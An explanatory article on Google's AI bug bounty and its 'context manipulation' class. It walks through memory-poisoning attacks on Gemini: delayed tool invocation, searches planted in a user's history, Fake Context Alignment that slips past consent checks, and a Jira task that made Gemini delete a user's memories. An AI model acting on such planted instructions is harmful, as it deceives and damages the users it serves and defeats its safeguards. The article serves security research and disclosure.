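# Context manipulation in Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program

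## How an outsider's text can change what an assistant remembers

Context manipulation is a type of attack on AI assistants in which an outsider secretly makes a lasting change to what another person's assistant remembers or draws on when it answers. The term comes from Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP), which has paid outside researchers since 6 October 2025 for reports of flaws in Google's AI products, including the Gemini assistant. In such programs, commonly known as bug bounties, a company publishes the kinds of flaw it will pay for, researchers report the flaws they find, and a panel decides whether each report fits one of those kinds and how much to pay for it.

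Tampering with an assistant's memory is hard to place on such a list. If a stranger's document plants a false note about a user in the assistant's memory, no password has leaked, and the memory feature has stored information roughly as designed. But the note then distorts the answers the user gets, perhaps for months. Assessors might disagree about whether this is a security flaw, misuse of a working feature, or just a bad answer, and the researcher's payment depends on which it is. With a named class for this kind of attack, both sides know what the researcher has to show.

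### Context and long-term memory

A language model answers from its context, which is all the text it has at that moment: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any files or emails the assistant has fetched, and any stored notes about the user. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) use "short-term memory" for what lasts only as long as the session. Long-term memory is kept in a separate store, and the assistant loads entries from it into later conversations.

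Gemini users can type such an entry into a settings page or ask the assistant during a chat to remember something. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the examples of a user who always wants vegetarian recipes, one who doesn't own a car and one who teaches English. The feature launched in November 2024 as "Saved Info", and Android Central's *Google's 'Saved Info' for Gemini can remember what you want, just ask* reported at the time that users could view, edit and delete everything in it. When an answer uses an entry, a "Your saved info" label usually appears among the sources below it, though Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

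Besides saved entries, Gemini can use past chats and, where the user has connected them, Google services such as Gmail, Calendar and Drive, through a newer feature called Personal Intelligence. Gemini Enterprise, the version for companies, builds its memory partly from connected email, calendars and documents. That memory is on by default, according to Google's *Configure personalization and memory*. Other people wrote much of this material, and anyone who knows a user's address can send an email to an inbox the assistant reads.

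This matters more because the model can't reliably tell its user's wishes from text it was only asked to read. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how text from trusted and untrusted sources enters the model as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), all processed by the same layers. Developers add labels to mark which text came from the user and which from a web page. These help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they create no hard security boundary. One explanation, from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), is that models identify who is speaking by how the text sounds, and tend to rely on the sound over the label when the two disagree.

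Prompt injection may never be fully preventable, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. David C considers it dangerous to compare the problem to SQL injection, as security engineers often do. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fix this by making the database treat whatever the visitor typed as data. A language model only predicts the next token from the ones before, so it has no separate category for data. David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. In the case of memory, the privilege is permission to write to the victim's store.

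If the root defect can't be fully fixed, a company whose bug bounty paid for every successful trick would keep paying for the same defect. It makes more sense to pay according to what the trick does to a victim.

### One false fact, from document to shopping list

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of a poisoned memory, in which a marketing page causes an assistant to record that its user prefers Brand X drinks. A shared file can have the same effect. For example, an outsider might share a guide to organising office parties with Anna, whose assistant has long-term memory.

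Nearly all of the guide is ordinary advice, but it also contains a passage meant for Anna's assistant, placed where she is unlikely to look. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. Nobody has opened the file yet, so the injection is present but no attack has succeeded.

Anna asks for a summary. The assistant loads the guide into its context beside her request and gives her a good summary. In the same exchange, it also stores a new fact, that Anna prefers Brand X drinks. In some products the model makes the entry by calling a memory tool. In others a separate program selects what to keep from the conversation, sometimes after the exchange has finished. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that this is too late for a defence that works in real time. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track where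 a stored entry came from, so the note about Brand X looks the same as one that Anna dictated herself.

Three weeks later she opens a new conversation and asks for a drinks list. The guide is no longer in the context, and the outsider has no part in this conversation. Google says Gemini analyses a prompt to determine whether saved info or past chats are relevant to it. An assistant that works this way would find the entry about drinks relevant, load it, and fill the list with Brand X.

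Pulipaka and colleagues put the sequence into two equations. Let *M* be the store of memories and *U* what the assistant receives in the first conversation, made up of Anna's request *q* and the document *d*. A writing function *W* decides what to add, so that the store afterwards is

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*).

In the later conversation Anna sends a new request *U′*. A retrieval function *R* picks entries from the store, and the model *G* produces the answer

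*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*)).

The document *d* is part of *U*, so it appears in the first equation. It does not appear in the second, where its only influence is through the altered store *M′*. Ordinary prompt injection requires the attacker's text to be in the context each time, whereas this attack requires only one successful write to the store.

For the attack to affect Anna, the assistant must write the false entry, retrieve it later and act on it. If she never asks about drinks, the entry may have no effect. Pulipaka and colleagues count the attack as a success only when all three steps have happened, whereas the formal definition that Dash and colleagues use requires only that the store hold the attacker's entry or a close paraphrase. Anyone assessing a report needs to know which standard applies, because a screenshot of a stored entry proves only the first step. The first equation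 covers only added entries, but memory poisoning, the usual name for tampering with an assistant's long-term memory without the user's consent, also includes changing and deleting them. Deleting a note about a user's nut allergy is arguably worse than adding a false one about soft drinks.

Anna's guide is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in content that the assistant reads on the user's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's model approves it. In direct prompt injection, which is what people usually mean by a jailbreak, the user types the instructions, typically to get a chatbot to break its own rules. The two differ in who wrote the instructions and whether the user knows about them. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) makes the same distinction.

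Both terms describe how an attack gets in, but not what it leaves behind. If the party guide had only caused the summary to include a line praising Brand X, with nothing stored, it would still have been a successful indirect injection. A user can also get an assistant to save an absurd rule about themselves, which is a lasting change but has no victim. Context manipulation requires both an outsider's influence over somebody else's assistant and an effect that persists. The boundary is less clear when an assistant consults old conversations as well as saved entries. Google introduced Gemini's use of past chats as a setting that is on by default, and a summary altered by an outsider could in principle resurface that way even though nobody saved a memory.

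It is hard to say how often people try any of this. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of two to three billion web pages a month, for known patterns of indirect injection. Some of the sites it found were trying to get assistants to promote their business over others, which is close to the Brand X case. Most attempts were crude, but those that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan could not cover private email or shared documents, which are more natural routes for an attack on one person's assistant. Security researchers had already shown that they could poison Gemini's memory.

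### From "abuse risk" to a separate program

Google first dealt with AI flaws through a program designed for what it calls abuse risks. It began rewarding reports of these in 2018, and researchers had found more than 750 within two years (SecurityWeek, 2020). Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines the term as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Its example is a social app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this feature to build a huge database of users.

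Google uses "security vulnerability" to mean a loophole that needs a fix. An abuse risk often belongs to the feature itself, and the usual remedy is to leave the feature running and add protections around it. Staff classified each report as a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or a non-issue. To count as significant, an abuse had to work at scale or affect privacy, and an attack that affected only the attacker's own experience would most likely not qualify. Google (2020) also limited rewards to reports that would lead to a change in the product's code, rather than the removal of individual pieces of abusive content.

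In October 2023 Google extended its rewards to generative AI. Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, tied the step to a commitment that Google and other AI companies had made at the White House that year. Crisp and Keller (2023) explained in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* that the criteria grew out of exercises by Google's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to test them. The prompt attack category covered injections that are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account or assets. It excluded using a product to produce offensive or false content in one's own session, including through jailbreaks.

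Anna's case would probably have qualified, because she saw nothing and a saved memory is plausibly part of her account. But the criteria didn't mention memory or how long a change lasts, which is unsurprising since Saved Info was still a year away. Despite its name, the "Manipulating Models" category doesn't fit her case. It covered attackers who tamper with a model's training data or trigger a hidden backdoor in it, whereas Anna uses the same model as everybody else and only the notes it receives about her have changed.

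These criteria became part of the Abuse VRP. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set payments between $100 and $13,337 based on an attack's impact and probability. The probability estimate included how likely the victim was to notice, so a hidden attack could already earn more than an obvious one, though concealment was only one factor in a general formula. In the first year, Google received over 150 AI reports and paid over $55,000 for them, and about one in six led to what it called key improvements (Google, 2025).

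Google launched the separate AI VRP on 6 October 2025. By then, it had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). A live-hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 led to over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and an earlier event led to more than $87,000. Together, these rewards exceed the reported total, so either the total leaves out some of the event money or Google paid part of it later.

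Google moved AI issues out of the Abuse VRP and into a program with its own rules because the old rules had confused researchers. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two of Google's security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, who conceded that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and that researchers had been unsure how the company handled AI-related abuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that one panel now considers each report and grants the highest reward available across the abuse and security tables. A researcher with a case like Anna's therefore no longer loses money because the report was misclassified. Complaints about content go through the feedback button in each product, which records details that Google's safety teams need, such as the model version.

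Some confusion remained after the new program launched. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were outside its scope, while TechRadar listed them among the flaws it covers. Both are partly right, because Google pays nothing for an injection that only makes a model say something it should not, but may pay for one that changes a victim's account or data.

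## Deciding whether a report qualifies and what it pays

The AI VRP's reward table sets payments by class of attack and by product. A report that an outsider has altered someone's assistant can therefore earn nothing, a few thousand dollars or $20,000, depending on how Google's panel classifies it. The panel must first rule out reports that belong elsewhere, then compare the rest with the definition of context manipulation and with the classes that pay more.

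### Whether the model is part of the flaw

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google treats a flaw as AI-related only if interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to it. One way to apply this test is to imagine the product without the model. Anna's party guide would then be harmless, because a file can't add anything to a memory store unless a model reads it. But if the settings page for saved entries failed to check who was logged in, a stranger could add a false entry to Anna's list with an ordinary web request. The entry would be just as false as the one planted by the party guide, but the flaw would be in the web page, so the report would belong in Google's general program.

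Google's other reward programs also cover some flaws in AI features. The account of Android rewards in heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* mentions logic errors in Gemini that let researchers bypass the lock screen on phones. Google has added reward categories for AI features to its Chrome program, so a report about an assistant built into the browser might go there.

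Google expects AI VRP reporters to verify the flaw themselves before submitting a report and to demonstrate an in-scope threat in plain language.

### What the program excludes

Google does not pay for jailbreaks, direct prompt injection, hallucinations, offensive output or alignment issues, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying it did not consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

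The reason is mostly how Google fixes such problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the safety teams correct them through long-term training of the whole model. A jailbreak report adds one more example to that training. A report that an outsider can write to the memory the assistant keeps for another user identifies something a product team can change, such as when the assistant may save an entry without asking.

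Indirect prompt injections can qualify for a reward. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of Google's own examples of qualifying attacks: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, likewise includes data theft and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection" in the program's focus. Some press accounts, such as Miliani's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (2025), put prompt injections out of scope without separating direct from indirect ones. Google's examples contradict this exclusion, which taken literally would rule out nearly every report of context manipulation.

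An indirect injection can therefore qualify through its effect on the victim. Google (2023) had already drawn the line in much the same place.

A false memory can be hard to classify because assistants also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. If Anna's assistant misreads an innocent remark and records that she prefers Brand X, that is a content problem to report through the feedback button. If the hidden passage in the party guide caused the entry, it is an attack. The entry could be worded identically in both cases, but a researcher can tell which happened by repeating the test with the hidden passage removed from the guide. If the false entry appears only when the passage is there, the passage very likely caused it.

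### What counts as context manipulation

Google defines context manipulation as repeatable, persistent and hidden manipulation of a victim's AI environment that needs little action from the victim. Its example is a calendar invite that makes an AI product store false information. The product might read the invite while answering a question about the week's meetings, and the false information would remain stored after the meeting has passed.

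The word "victim" means that the change must reach somebody else's account. Researchers often start testing memory attacks by planting an entry in their own account, which is a sensible way to develop an attack but isn't enough for a report. A convincing demonstration uses two accounts: the attacker's sends the invite or shares the file, and the victim's shows the result. If the attack works only when the victim pastes the attacker's text into the chat, it starts to resemble direct injection, even though a second person is involved.

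"Repeatable" could mean that the attacker can carry out the attack again, or that its effect keeps coming back. The first reading fits the wording better, since Google asks separately for persistence. It also suits language models, which may follow a hidden passage once but not the next time. The definition sets no minimum success rate. An attack that works in three attempts out of ten is arguably still repeatable, particularly if the attacker can easily send another invite. A single success that nobody can reproduce probably isn't. If a report gives the number of attempts and successes, the panel can decide.

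A persistent manipulation must outlast the exchange that caused it. A saved memory does this when it reappears in a new conversation. Past chats are harder to judge. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes the class as persistent manipulation of "an AI environment", which is broad enough to include past chats as well as saved memories. But the researcher would have to show that the assistant later draws on the altered chat, not just that the chat is still in the list.

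Dash and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues disagree about whether the false entry must affect a later answer. Google's example suggests that a stored entry can be enough to qualify, because the product only has to store false information. A report is still stronger if it shows the entry changing a later answer, because this proves that the product uses the entry and gives the panel some idea of the damage.

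An attack may be hidden because the instructions are invisible in the invite, because the assistant saves the entry without telling the user, or both. The clearest case is when Anna sees neither the instructions nor the change. If the assistant notifies her that it has saved something, only the instructions are hidden, and the report is weaker to a degree that depends on the notice. A small label that disappears after a few seconds is easy to miss, but a box that shows the proposed entry and waits for approval would probably defeat the claim.

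Approval also counts as action by the victim. People normally use an assistant to get summaries or check their calendars, so an attack that relies on such a request should meet the condition. One that requires the victim to change a setting or dismiss a warning probably fails it. Attacks that take effect only after the victim types some common word fall in between, because the victim has to act but would have typed the word anyway.

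### When a better-paid class fits

TechRadar reports that the program's eight classes are labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse, since Google merged its tables for the two. Context manipulation is an A class, which fits Google's older idea of an abuse risk. The highest base rewards below come from SecurityWeek and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

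| Class | What it covers | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changing a victim's account or data with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaking a victim's sensitive information without approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Planting lasting web-page code that other users see on a Google-branded site, without a warning that it is user-generated | $5,000 |
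| Model theft | Extracting a model's complete, confidential parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Altering a victim's AI environment repeatably, persistently and covertly | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Extracting data from resources that should be inaccessible | Under $5,000 |
| Unauthorized usage | Enabling server-side features without authorization | Under $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stopping a product from working for someone else | Under $5,000 |

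Context manipulation is most easily confused with a rogue action. A saved memory is data in the victim's account, so poisoning one arguably modifies that data. If that were enough to make it a rogue action, the class for context manipulation would have almost nothing left to cover. The difference must lie in the words "clear security impact", and Google's examples show roughly what they mean. According to heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, a manipulated calendar entry that operates someone's shutters and lights is a rogue action. Google's example of context manipulation also starts with a calendar invite, but it changes the information the assistant holds about the victim instead of making the assistant do something to the victim's home.

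This line does not always match the amount of harm. Opening a stranger's shutters pays up to four times as much as deleting a note about a nut allergy, although the deletion could put someone in hospital. A researcher might argue that a health risk is a clear security impact, but the examples favour direct actions, and the panel could reasonably reply that a person still has to cook the meal before the deletion causes harm.

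Sensitive data exfiltration is easier to distinguish from context manipulation because it takes information out of the victim's account, while poisoning a memory adds false information. One attack can do both, for instance by planting a memory that makes the assistant send details of later conversations to an outsider. The memory is then only the means of keeping the leak going, and the researcher should report the leak. Similarly, a planted memory that leads the assistant to unlock a door a week later is a means to a rogue action.

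Lower-paying categories can overlap. An entry that makes an assistant refuse every request might count as denial of service, but it would also meet the definition of context manipulation, which pays more. A wrong label doesn't reduce the researcher's payment, since the panel grants the highest reward available. But the panel can only classify what the report demonstrates. If a report shows a false entry and speculates that it might one day unlock a door, the panel can classify only the false entry.

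### A falsified email summary

In July 2025, 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, published a case that tests these boundaries. A researcher found that an email could contain text invisible to its recipient but readable by Gemini. When the recipient asked Gemini to summarise the email, the summary included a false warning, apparently from Google, that their password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. The report predates the AI VRP, so the classification that follows is an interpretation of the later rules, not a decision by Google.

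The model is integral to the attack, since the email looks harmless until Gemini reads it. The attack isn't a jailbreak, because an outsider wrote the instructions and the recipient didn't know about them. It meets most of the definition of context manipulation, since it affects another person's account, conceals its source, and only requires the victim to ask for a summary.

The attack probably fails on persistence, because it changes one summary and leaves nothing in Gemini's memory. A new conversation about something else would be unaffected. If staying in the inbox counted as persistence, the requirement would no longer exclude anything, because nearly every malicious email stays there until someone deletes it. The argument for counting it is still fair, since Gemini may read the email again next month and the inbox is arguably part of the victim's AI environment.

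The classes that pay more don't fit this case well. Gemini changes nothing in the account and sends nothing out, and a victim who reads a password to a stranger over the phone discloses it themselves. Phishing enablement covers lasting injection of web-page code, and only where Google considers the result a convincing route for an attack. The attack's purpose matches that class, and a summary inside Gmail carries Google's authority, but a temporary line of text in a summary seems not to meet those conditions. The case most likely earns nothing as context manipulation and has a weak claim as phishing enablement.

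The attack would fit Google's definition closely if the same email made Gemini save a note that the user's account was compromised, and the warning then reappeared in unrelated conversations.

### Product tiers and the size of a payment

Google divides its AI products into three tiers: flagship, standard and other. The flagship tier contains the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier contains AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. The "other" tier covers the remaining AI features in Google products, with some exceptions. Most realistic cases of memory poisoning through an email or an invite would involve flagship products.

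Particle.news reports a reward of up to $5,000 for context manipulation, which must be the flagship amount if, as is usual, this class pays most for flagship products. It gives no figures for the lower tiers. Miliani reports that the program's smallest cash reward is $100, for denial of service in a standard product, so context manipulation in a standard product should pay between $100 and $5,000. Even the $100 minimum is doubtful for the "other" tier. Since the smallest cash reward is in the standard tier, Google may pay no cash for some classes below it.

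Rewards for the two best-paid classes drop much less outside the flagship products. A rogue action pays up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Data exfiltration pays up to $15,000 in either kind of product and up to $10,000 in the "other" tier.

Google then adjusts the base reward for the quality and novelty of the report, using the same multipliers as its general program. Miliani quotes the announcement as saying that these could raise a $20,000 base to as much as $30,000. The largest combined multiplier is therefore

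30,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.5.

Suppose that Anna's assistant is Gemini and that a researcher shows the party guide planting the Brand X entry from another account. If the panel accepts this as context manipulation in a flagship product and grants the full base reward, an ordinary report earns $5,000. If the multipliers apply equally to every class, an excellent report of a new technique earns at most

5,000 × 1.5 = $7,500.

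The researcher can give the money to charity instead, in which case Google has offered to double it, for a donation of $15,000.

Even the best report of context manipulation would therefore earn less than half the base reward for a rogue action in a flagship product. This gives researchers a good reason to keep working on a poisoned memory until it makes the assistant take a rogue action, and Google has said it wants them to focus on the flaws with the highest impact. But it also gives them less reason to look for slower harms that involve no rogue action, such as months of slightly wrong advice.

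The amounts in the new table reflect differences within a class less than Google's earlier abuse rules did. A false preference for a soft drink and a deleted allergy note have the same maximum, although the words "up to" may let the panel pay less for the false preference.

### Payouts and changes since launch

Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid across all its reward programs. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI VRP, but heise online attributes only $390,000 to it. The lower figure is more plausible because the program existed for less than three months of that year, and Google's $400,000 AI hacking event in Tokyo took place in April, before the program opened.

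By that figure, the AI VRP paid nearly as much in its first twelve weeks as the $430,000 Google had reported for AI flaws over the previous two years. Part of the increase may come from a live-hacking event in Mexico City in October, where researchers earned $566,000 for flaws in AI, Android and Cloud products. Neither account lists context manipulation separately, so the totals don't show how often Google has paid for it.

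The class and its reward appear unchanged since October 2025. Google overhauled some of its rewards in spring 2026, but *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes changes to the Android and Chrome programs. Android's top reward rose to $1.5 million, while Chrome's payments fell. The AI VRP was still operating that summer, when Kotheimer and Di Bartolo presented it at DEF CON.

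In October 2026 Google paused part of a separate program for its open-source software. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the pause to a flood of AI submissions. Google had warned in March about reports of bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause is temporary and applies to product vulnerability reports sent to the open-source program, so it is no reason to hold back a report about Gemini's memory.

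## How Google has judged reports of altered Gemini memory

Google publishes how much it pays researchers in total but rarely explains how it judged individual reports. Most of what outsiders know about its view of memory attacks comes from five reports that researchers later described publicly. The first reached Google in December 2024, ten months before the AI VRP and its context manipulation class existed. None of the researchers says that Google put their report in that class, so anyone using these cases as precedents has to work out how they would fit it.

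### A memory saved on the user's next reply

In late 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a document could change what Gemini had stored about its user. He used Gemini Advanced, the paid subscription that then included the memory feature. Putting a direct instruction in the document failed because Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing material from an untrusted source.

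Rehberger got round this with delayed tool invocation, which he explains in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. The document makes Gemini write a condition into the conversation, so that Gemini saves to memory only if the user's next message contains a certain common word. Gemini then treats the save as something the user has just asked for. Anna's party guide could work this way if the summary ended by asking whether she wanted more ideas.

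The test document was about Albert Einstein. After summarising it, Gemini offered to tell the user more, and a reply of "yes", "sure" or even "no" would have triggered the save. Gemini recorded that its user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini how old he was to confirm that it would use the false entry. The entry would have stayed in the account until somebody deleted it.

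The victim could have noticed the condition by reading the summary carefully. Gemini also displayed a notice when it saved the memory, with a link to the list of saved entries.

Google assessed the report as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* reproduces the reasons Google gave Ars Technica. Google considered the likelihood low because an attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then triggering its contents. It considered the impact low because Gemini's memory "has limited impact on a user session". Google added that the attack was not a scalable, specific vector of abuse.

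Rehberger disagreed about the impact. He compared the attack to memory corruption in ordinary software, which he called "pretty bad". He said that an assistant with altered memories might withhold information, avoid certain subjects or misinform its user. He considered the notice a real safeguard but said many users might ignore it.

Google's argument about likelihood is reasonable for the first step, since someone has to get this particular file to each victim. It is weaker for the rest, because asking for a summary and answering a follow-up question are normal ways to use an assistant. The argument about impact has a bigger problem, because it covers only a single session and a saved memory does its damage over many later ones. One commenter on Slashdot pointed out that medical advice meant for a 102-year-old could look correct when the user checked it and still be wrong for that user.

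The report was probably within scope under Google's 2023 criteria, although the visible condition and the notice made it less clear that the attack was invisible to the victim. The low rating was the larger obstacle to a reward. Embrace The Red mentions no reward. In its ticket, Google left open the possibility that the product team would fix the flaw anyway.

Rehberger had reported delayed tool invocation itself more than a year earlier, as part of attacks that leaked data. According to Techzine, Google responded by restricting the links used to leak the data, but did nothing else to stop the technique. The technique was therefore still available when Gemini gained a memory.

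The later definition of context manipulation would help a report like Rehberger's because it requires persistence and does not mention scale, but the notice would still count against the report.

### Searches the user never made

In April 2025 the security company Tenable reported an attack that worked without a document or a new memory. At the time, Gemini could use a user's Google search history to personalise its answers. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* describes a web page that secretly made a visitor's browser send searches the attacker had chosen. Google recorded these in the visitor's history, and Gemini later read them as if the visitor had typed them.

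The victim had to visit the page and later start a conversation with Gemini. In Tenable's demonstration, a greeting was enough to make Gemini display a link whose address contained the victim's saved information. Following the link would have sent that information, which could include a name, a location and personal preferences, to the attacker's server. An attentive victim might have been suspicious of the link or noticed the strange searches in their history. Tenable doesn't say how long the searches remained effective, but they could presumably influence Gemini for as long as they stayed in the history it read.

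This attack leaked the victim's long-term memory but did not change it. It altered the victim's search history, which Gemini also drew on. An attacker can therefore manipulate someone's AI environment without changing any saved memories.

Google classified the report as an abuse risk the day after Tenable submitted it, and paid a bounty five days later. Tenable does not give the amount. The repair took much longer, and Google asked Tenable more than once to delay publication. On 10 July it was still working on the problem. Tenable published its advisory on 25 July, sixteen weeks after the report, and by then Google had rolled back the vulnerable model. In September, Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) described the flaw as one of three in Gemini products, all since fixed, that had exposed users' private data.

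Both Rehberger's report and Tenable's described abuse risks in Google's terms, so that label doesn't explain why Google paid Tenable within a week. Google gave no reasons, but two differences probably mattered. Tenable's attack disclosed private information, and it started from a web page, which one attacker can show to thousands of people. That reach would answer Google's earlier objection to Rehberger about scale. Under the current rules, Tenable's report would most likely earn a reward for sensitive data exfiltration.

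### A "yes" to a question the user didn't hear

Other researchers had meanwhile applied delayed tool invocation to more of Gemini's tools. On 22 February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported that calendar invites, emails and shared documents could make Gemini delete a victim's appointments, open the windows of a smart home or stream the victim over Zoom. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, which was very different from the assessment Google had just given Rehberger. Their list of threats included long-term memory poisoning, which they credited Rehberger with demonstrating.

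They had not managed it themselves. Later, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach wrote that the technique had worked with every tool except the features with long-term effects, as though Google had a stricter check there. Google may have strengthened that check after Rehberger's report, or the check may have worked better against calendar invites than against uploaded files.

Google responded to the February report by requiring users to confirm more of Gemini's sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and adding classifiers that filter out injected instructions. Yair then looked for a way past these defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes what he found and reported to Google on 17 August 2025.

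The new entry point was phone notifications. On Android, Gemini can read a user's notifications aloud, including messages from WhatsApp, Slack and SMS, so anyone who can message the victim can put text into Gemini's context. Delayed tool invocation now failed every time Yair tried it. But if Gemini first asked the user outright whether to do something and the user said yes, Gemini did it. Yair inferred from these tests that a security check was probably comparing the user's reply with Gemini's previous output to see whether "yes" made sense as permission.

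Yair's technique, which he named Fake Context Alignment, exploits the difference between what such a check reads and what the user understands. In one version, Gemini asks the real question in a language the victim doesn't speak, followed by a harmless question in English. In another, the real question is in the text of a link, which Gemini displays on the screen but doesn't read aloud. A victim who is driving hears only the harmless question and answers yes. The conversation then appears to contain valid consent to the hidden question.

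Yair combined both versions to get Gemini to save a false name for the user, "Danny". He also used the technique to create a recurring task that would read the user's recent messages every evening. Gemini's memories are tied to the account, so an entry planted through the phone would also affect Gemini on the victim's tablet, computer or smart speaker until the victim found and removed it. Anyone looking at the screen could have seen the odd question or link, but people often have notifications read to them because they can't look. SafeBreach doesn't say whether Gemini also displayed its usual notice about a new memory.

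Google made the problem a high priority and confirmed on 14 November 2025 that better content classifiers had mitigated the attacks. Google made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims. Neither account includes a severity rating, a class or a reward.

Google treated Yair's report as more urgent than Rehberger's, which it had rated low, but this may not mean that it now takes altered memory more seriously. Besides memory, Yair's report covered smart-home devices, video streaming and faked messages from trusted contacts, and any of these could have made it urgent.

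It is also unclear which rules applied, because Yair reported the flaw seven weeks before the AI VRP opened and Google confirmed the fix more than five weeks after it opened. The program name in a researcher's account doesn't always show which rules applied. In its statement, Google says the February report arrived through the "AI Vulnerability Reward Program", but elsewhere it describes AI reports from before the launch as part of the Abuse VRP.

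### An email worth $1,337 and a task worth $15,000

Only one researcher, Behi, has published dollar amounts for attacks of this kind. Behi describes two awards in *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug*. The first award, $1,337 for a malicious email that altered Gemini's memory, came a few days after the report. Behi gives no further details of what the email changed or what the victim could see.

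The second attack targeted Gemini Enterprise, which companies can connect to outside services such as Jira, a tool for assigning and tracking work. Behi set up two accounts in the same Jira workspace, one for the attacker and one for the victim. Using the attacker's account, Behi created a task, put instructions for Gemini in its description and assigned it to the victim. When the victim asked Gemini for a summary of their Jira tasks, Gemini deleted every memory it had saved about the victim.

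The victim only had to make an ordinary request, with no trigger word or second question, because Gemini Enterprise normally required approval before sending an email or changing a calendar but not before changing its own memory. According to Behi, memory was the only data that Gemini would modify without approval.

The victim got a one-word reply instead of a summary, which was odd but didn't show that any memories had been deleted. They could have found the instructions by opening the task in Jira. Behi checked the victim's saved memories afterwards and found none. The account doesn't mention a way to restore them, so the loss may have been permanent.

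Behi published the account on 12 March 2026 and says the work began "a few months" earlier. Both reports therefore probably came after the AI VRP opened in October 2025, though the first could be older. The $15,000 award came a few weeks after the second report. Behi does not say which program or class either award fell under.

### Where the $15,000 could have come from

The second award, $15,000, is three times the maximum that Particle.news reports for context manipulation. The multipliers would raise that $5,000 maximum only to $7,500, and a different product tier wouldn't raise it further, because $5,000 is already the amount for flagship products. If Google paid the $15,000 for context manipulation, the base reward must have been at least $10,000, and the $5,000 figure would be badly wrong or out of date.

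A rogue action is a better match. SecurityWeek lists a $15,000 reward, the amount Behi received, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a standard product. Wiping a memory store changes the victim's data and is a more obvious harm than adding a false preference. The tier is uncertain because the published lists put the Gemini apps in the flagship group without saying whether that includes Gemini Enterprise. If it does, $15,000 would be less than the full base reward.

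If the panel treated every change to memory as a rogue action, the first award was surprisingly small. The malicious email also changed data in a victim's account, yet the report of it earned only $1,337. Perhaps the panel regards deleting everything as a clear security impact and adding or altering an entry as context manipulation. The first report may also have been weaker, or Google may have judged it under the older abuse rules. Google probably didn't use those rules for the second award, which exceeds their $13,337 maximum.

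Google's program for its cloud products could also have paid $15,000. A March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offers $5,000 to $15,000 in the two highest product tiers for certain flaws that require interaction with the victim. One example is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the victim's browser perform an action under the victim's login. Behi's task worked in much the same way, but used an assistant instead of the browser.

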